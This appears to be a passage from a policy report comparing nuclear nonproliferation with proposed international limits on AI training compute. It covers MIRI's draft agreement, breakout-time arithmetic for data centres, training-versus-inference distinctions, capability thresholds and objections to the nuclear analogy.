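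*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by MIRI's governance team, would set much lower limits. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴, and many were available to download. Governments can't recall those models, but they could stop anyone from improving them much, so the agreement would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored site.

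Other proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which give numerical limits. One of the four is the MIRI draft. Of the other three, the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ operations, and those by Miotti and Aguirre would each ban it above 10²⁷. The MIRI and Al Ramiah limits would have blocked GPT-4, which took about 2×10²⁵ operations to train, while the other two would allow about fifty times that much. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need, and recommends a low limit for that reason.

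A supplier can't determine any of these numbers from a component before shipping it. An EUV machine has no operation count. A chip has a known speed, but the threshold applies to a total, which depends on how many chips the buyer connects and how long they run. Model weights are the best case, because the training is over and the developer knows how large it was. An outsider with only the file can see how many weights the model has, but not how much data the developer trained it on.

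### Breakout in a data centre

Suppose a company buys 100,000 chips to run a hosted model, then decides to train one. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training achieves 40% of that. The chips together perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4×10¹⁹ operations a second,

so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ / (4×10¹⁹) = 2.5×10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

With 10,000 chips it takes about 290 days. The table gives the time for other sizes.

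| Chips | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 16 | 500 years | 50 years | 5 years |

MIRI's draft gives two years for the bottom right-hand figure because it assumes 50% utilization and less precise arithmetic, which runs faster. On those assumptions, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

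A month is close to the breakout time of a small enrichment plant. A plant that supplies one reactor could make enough uranium for a bomb in about 16 days, but its owner would still have to build the bomb. A newly trained model needs further tuning before its owner can copy and use it. But the company also needs training data and know-how, and a site built for inference may lack the fast connections that training requires.

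Customers would notice if a large service disappeared for a month, but an owner who diverted only a quarter of the chips could keep most of the service running and finish in about four months.

A supplier can't prevent training by selling only enough chips for inference, because inference usually needs more chips than training does. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio in which inference uses about four times as much computing as training, and predicts that inference's share will grow. Kemp made the same point about enrichment, where any plant big enough to fuel a power reactor can also enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

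The MIRI draft tries to lengthen breakout time in other ways. It would let its governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year and would gather chips into declared sites, which governments could more easily watch and, if necessary, disable. The draft also considers destroying existing chips and closing the factories. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, but everyone would lose the benefits of AI in the meantime. The draft opts for monitoring instead, which leaves breakout time short and depends on other governments acting quickly.

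### Why a fixed number wears out

If better training methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1×10²⁵

in two years. The 10,000 chips that now need 290 days would then need 32. At 20 times a year, near the top of the plausible range for developers who are catching up, the requirement would fall to 2.5×10²³ and the same chips would finish in 17 hours.

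A regulator has to keep lowering its computing threshold to catch models of the same ability. The European Commission can change its threshold without a full vote of Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). But a lower threshold also catches more ordinary work and makes smaller groups of chips important. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

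That could happen within a decade. One H100 performs about 1.3×10²² operations in a year, roughly an eight-thousandth of 10²⁶. The requirement would fall that far in about eight years if it dropped by a factor of three each year, or in three years if it dropped by a factor of 20 each year. It may take longer, because the newer methods studied so far have saved much less computing in small runs than in large ones.

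Enrichment has no such problem, because the separative work in a bomb's worth of uranium is the same now as it was in 1945.

MIRI's draft would slow the erosion by restricting research. It would prohibit or monitor work on more efficient training and better AI chips, and it would allow approved training runs to use only methods on an official list. These restrictions are logical, because a limit on computing achieves little if methods keep improving, but they make the chip limits only as strong as the controls on know-how.

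Developers can also stay under a threshold using existing methods. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an already trained model, and using more computing on each answer. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, 1% is 10²⁴, which a thousand chips can do in a month. Neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one counts the computing a model uses after training.

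### Allowing chips to run models but not train them

Restricting training but not inference would let a country use AI without building its own frontier models, much as buying reactor fuel lets it have nuclear power without enriching uranium. The distinction has a physical basis in how much servers must communicate. In a large training run, thousands of servers work on different examples and must repeatedly combine their adjustments to the model's weights, while a server that only answers questions can work almost alone. Slow connections between servers would therefore hinder training far more than inference.

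Suppose that each server holds a full copy of a model with 70 billion weights, that each adjustment takes two bytes, and that the server can send only one gigabit a second. Sending one set of adjustments takes

70×10⁹ × 2 × 8 / 10⁹ = 1,120 seconds,

or about 19 minutes. A run with 100,000 rounds would spend more than three and a half years on this alone. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second sends about 0.32 megabits of answers, so the limit would hardly affect it.

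Developers can adapt to limits on connection speed. If the servers combined their adjustments only once every hundred rounds, the time spent sending them would fall to 13 days. Researchers have trained smaller models this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such limits as promising because they seem harder to fake than other simple measures and need little new technology, but it lists many drawbacks, including that the limits depend on how developers currently train models.

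Reinforcement learning already makes training hard to separate from inference. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model had to write 16 attempts at every problem, which is inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that this kind of training needs fewer updates between devices, which makes it easier to spread over distant sites. An inference centre can also produce millions of worked answers for another site to use in distillation.

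After the 2022 rules, Nvidia made chips for China with slower connections, which were a mild version of this limit. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on one type of these chips, the H800. The H800's connections to other chips in the same server were a little under half as fast as the H100's, which was far from slow enough to stop training.

A supplier can at least check connection speed before shipping. The supplier could sell sealed servers with slow network ports, or chips designed to be poor at training. The buyer might open the servers and replace the ports, so someone would have to inspect them on site.

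The distinction between running a model and training one is of little use for the other components. A lithography machine prints both kinds of chip, and anyone who has a model's weights can run the model or train it further. A hosted service does enforce the distinction, because its customers can only run the model, although they can still use its answers to train another one.

Even a perfect line between training and inference would not separate harmful use from harmless use, because a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is only running it. The MIRI draft concentrates on training because it judged in 2025 that existing models were not yet capable enough to be catastrophically dangerous to run. It accepts that once a model is that capable, governments will have to control inference too, and it is uncertain how difficult that would be.

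### Testing what a model can do

Developers' own danger levels come closest to what governments worry about. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines a capability threshold as an ability that could pose an unacceptable risk to society if nobody took precautions. Its example is an AI system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and contagious pathogen. The Critical level for cyber ability in OpenAI's safety policy roughly covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

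Testing for such an ability requires a finished model, so this line doesn't help suppliers of lithography machines, memory or chips. It can help a developer decide whether to share a model's weights, because the developer can test the model first. But the model may do poorly only because the testers didn't find the right way to prompt it, and the recipient can also train it further or give it better tools. Uranium enriched to 4% stays at 4% until someone enriches it further, whereas a model's test result is only a lower bound on what it will be able to do later.

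Ability tests work best when the supplier hosts the model, because the supplier can repeat the tests, add safeguards and withdraw the model if it proves more dangerous than expected. People can still disagree about the results, as the American government and Anthropic did over Fable 5.

A dangerous ability also has good uses, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners. A supplier can use an ability threshold to identify which models need care, but still has to decide which customers to trust and which requests to refuse.

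Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to regulate what states do with technologies like AI than to limit who has them. They acknowledge that this usually means responding after the damage is done. The owner of a hosted model, however, can refuse a request before any damage occurs.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. Experts probably don't want to rely on one type because counting operations is useful for deciding which training runs to examine in advance, while ability tests are useful for deciding what to release. It is still unclear where the thresholds should be set.

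### Does generality defeat the comparison?

An AI Frontiers article objects that AI is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is the bomb. Most uses of AI will probably be commercial, and many military ones, such as helping officers make decisions, don't involve weapons directly. The article adds that more physics PhDs would also help a country build weapons of mass destruction, but nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons.

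The comparison with physics degrees is weak because each physicist takes years to train, while a model can be copied thousands of times in a day. A technology with many good uses can still be withheld. Nuclear suppliers restrict enrichment technology even though it has an ordinary civilian use.

Withholding a component can do more harm when it has many uses. A country refused an enrichment plant can still buy fuel, but a country refused AI chips may lose medical research, industrial software and much else, unless someone sells it access to models or computing power. Withholding bare stacks of high-bandwidth memory does much less harm than withholding DUV lithography machines.

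Generality also makes conditional sales harder to police. A data centre may hold hospital records, company secrets and government files on the same machines, so its owner has good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. The MIRI draft would allow lighter physical inspection and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, but concedes that governments may see such differences in treatment as unfair.

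### When a little more AI matters

AI Frontiers also argues that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value, since even one old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI is more like aircraft carriers or electricity. Its value rises with quality and quantity, so a country with a slightly worse model is only slightly worse off.

This is broadly right, although the nuclear case also has degrees. A country with enrichment plants but no bomb already worries its neighbours, because it could build one quickly. Some uses of AI may also have thresholds. A model that is almost good enough to help an amateur make a pathogen does little harm, but a slightly better one might do a great deal.

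Because chips add value gradually, the case for banning them is weaker but the case for delaying a rival's access is stronger. If a rival falls behind by a year's worth of chips, the supplier gains something that year, even if the rival smuggles in some chips and catches up later. An imperfect control on centrifuges gives less lasting protection, because a country that evades it once may have the bomb for good. But delaying access to chips is also harder to justify to other governments, since there is no single moment of danger that they all want to prevent.

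The article accepts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its first owner a lasting advantage and so have an all-or-nothing value, but it treats the idea as ambiguous and unproven. MIRI's draft rests on the opposite judgment, that a single superintelligence built anywhere could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most people still regard the treaty as a partial success. If one superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, that record would be a poor standard for AI, because a single failure would be too many. Withholding a component would then help only by giving governments time to agree on something stronger.
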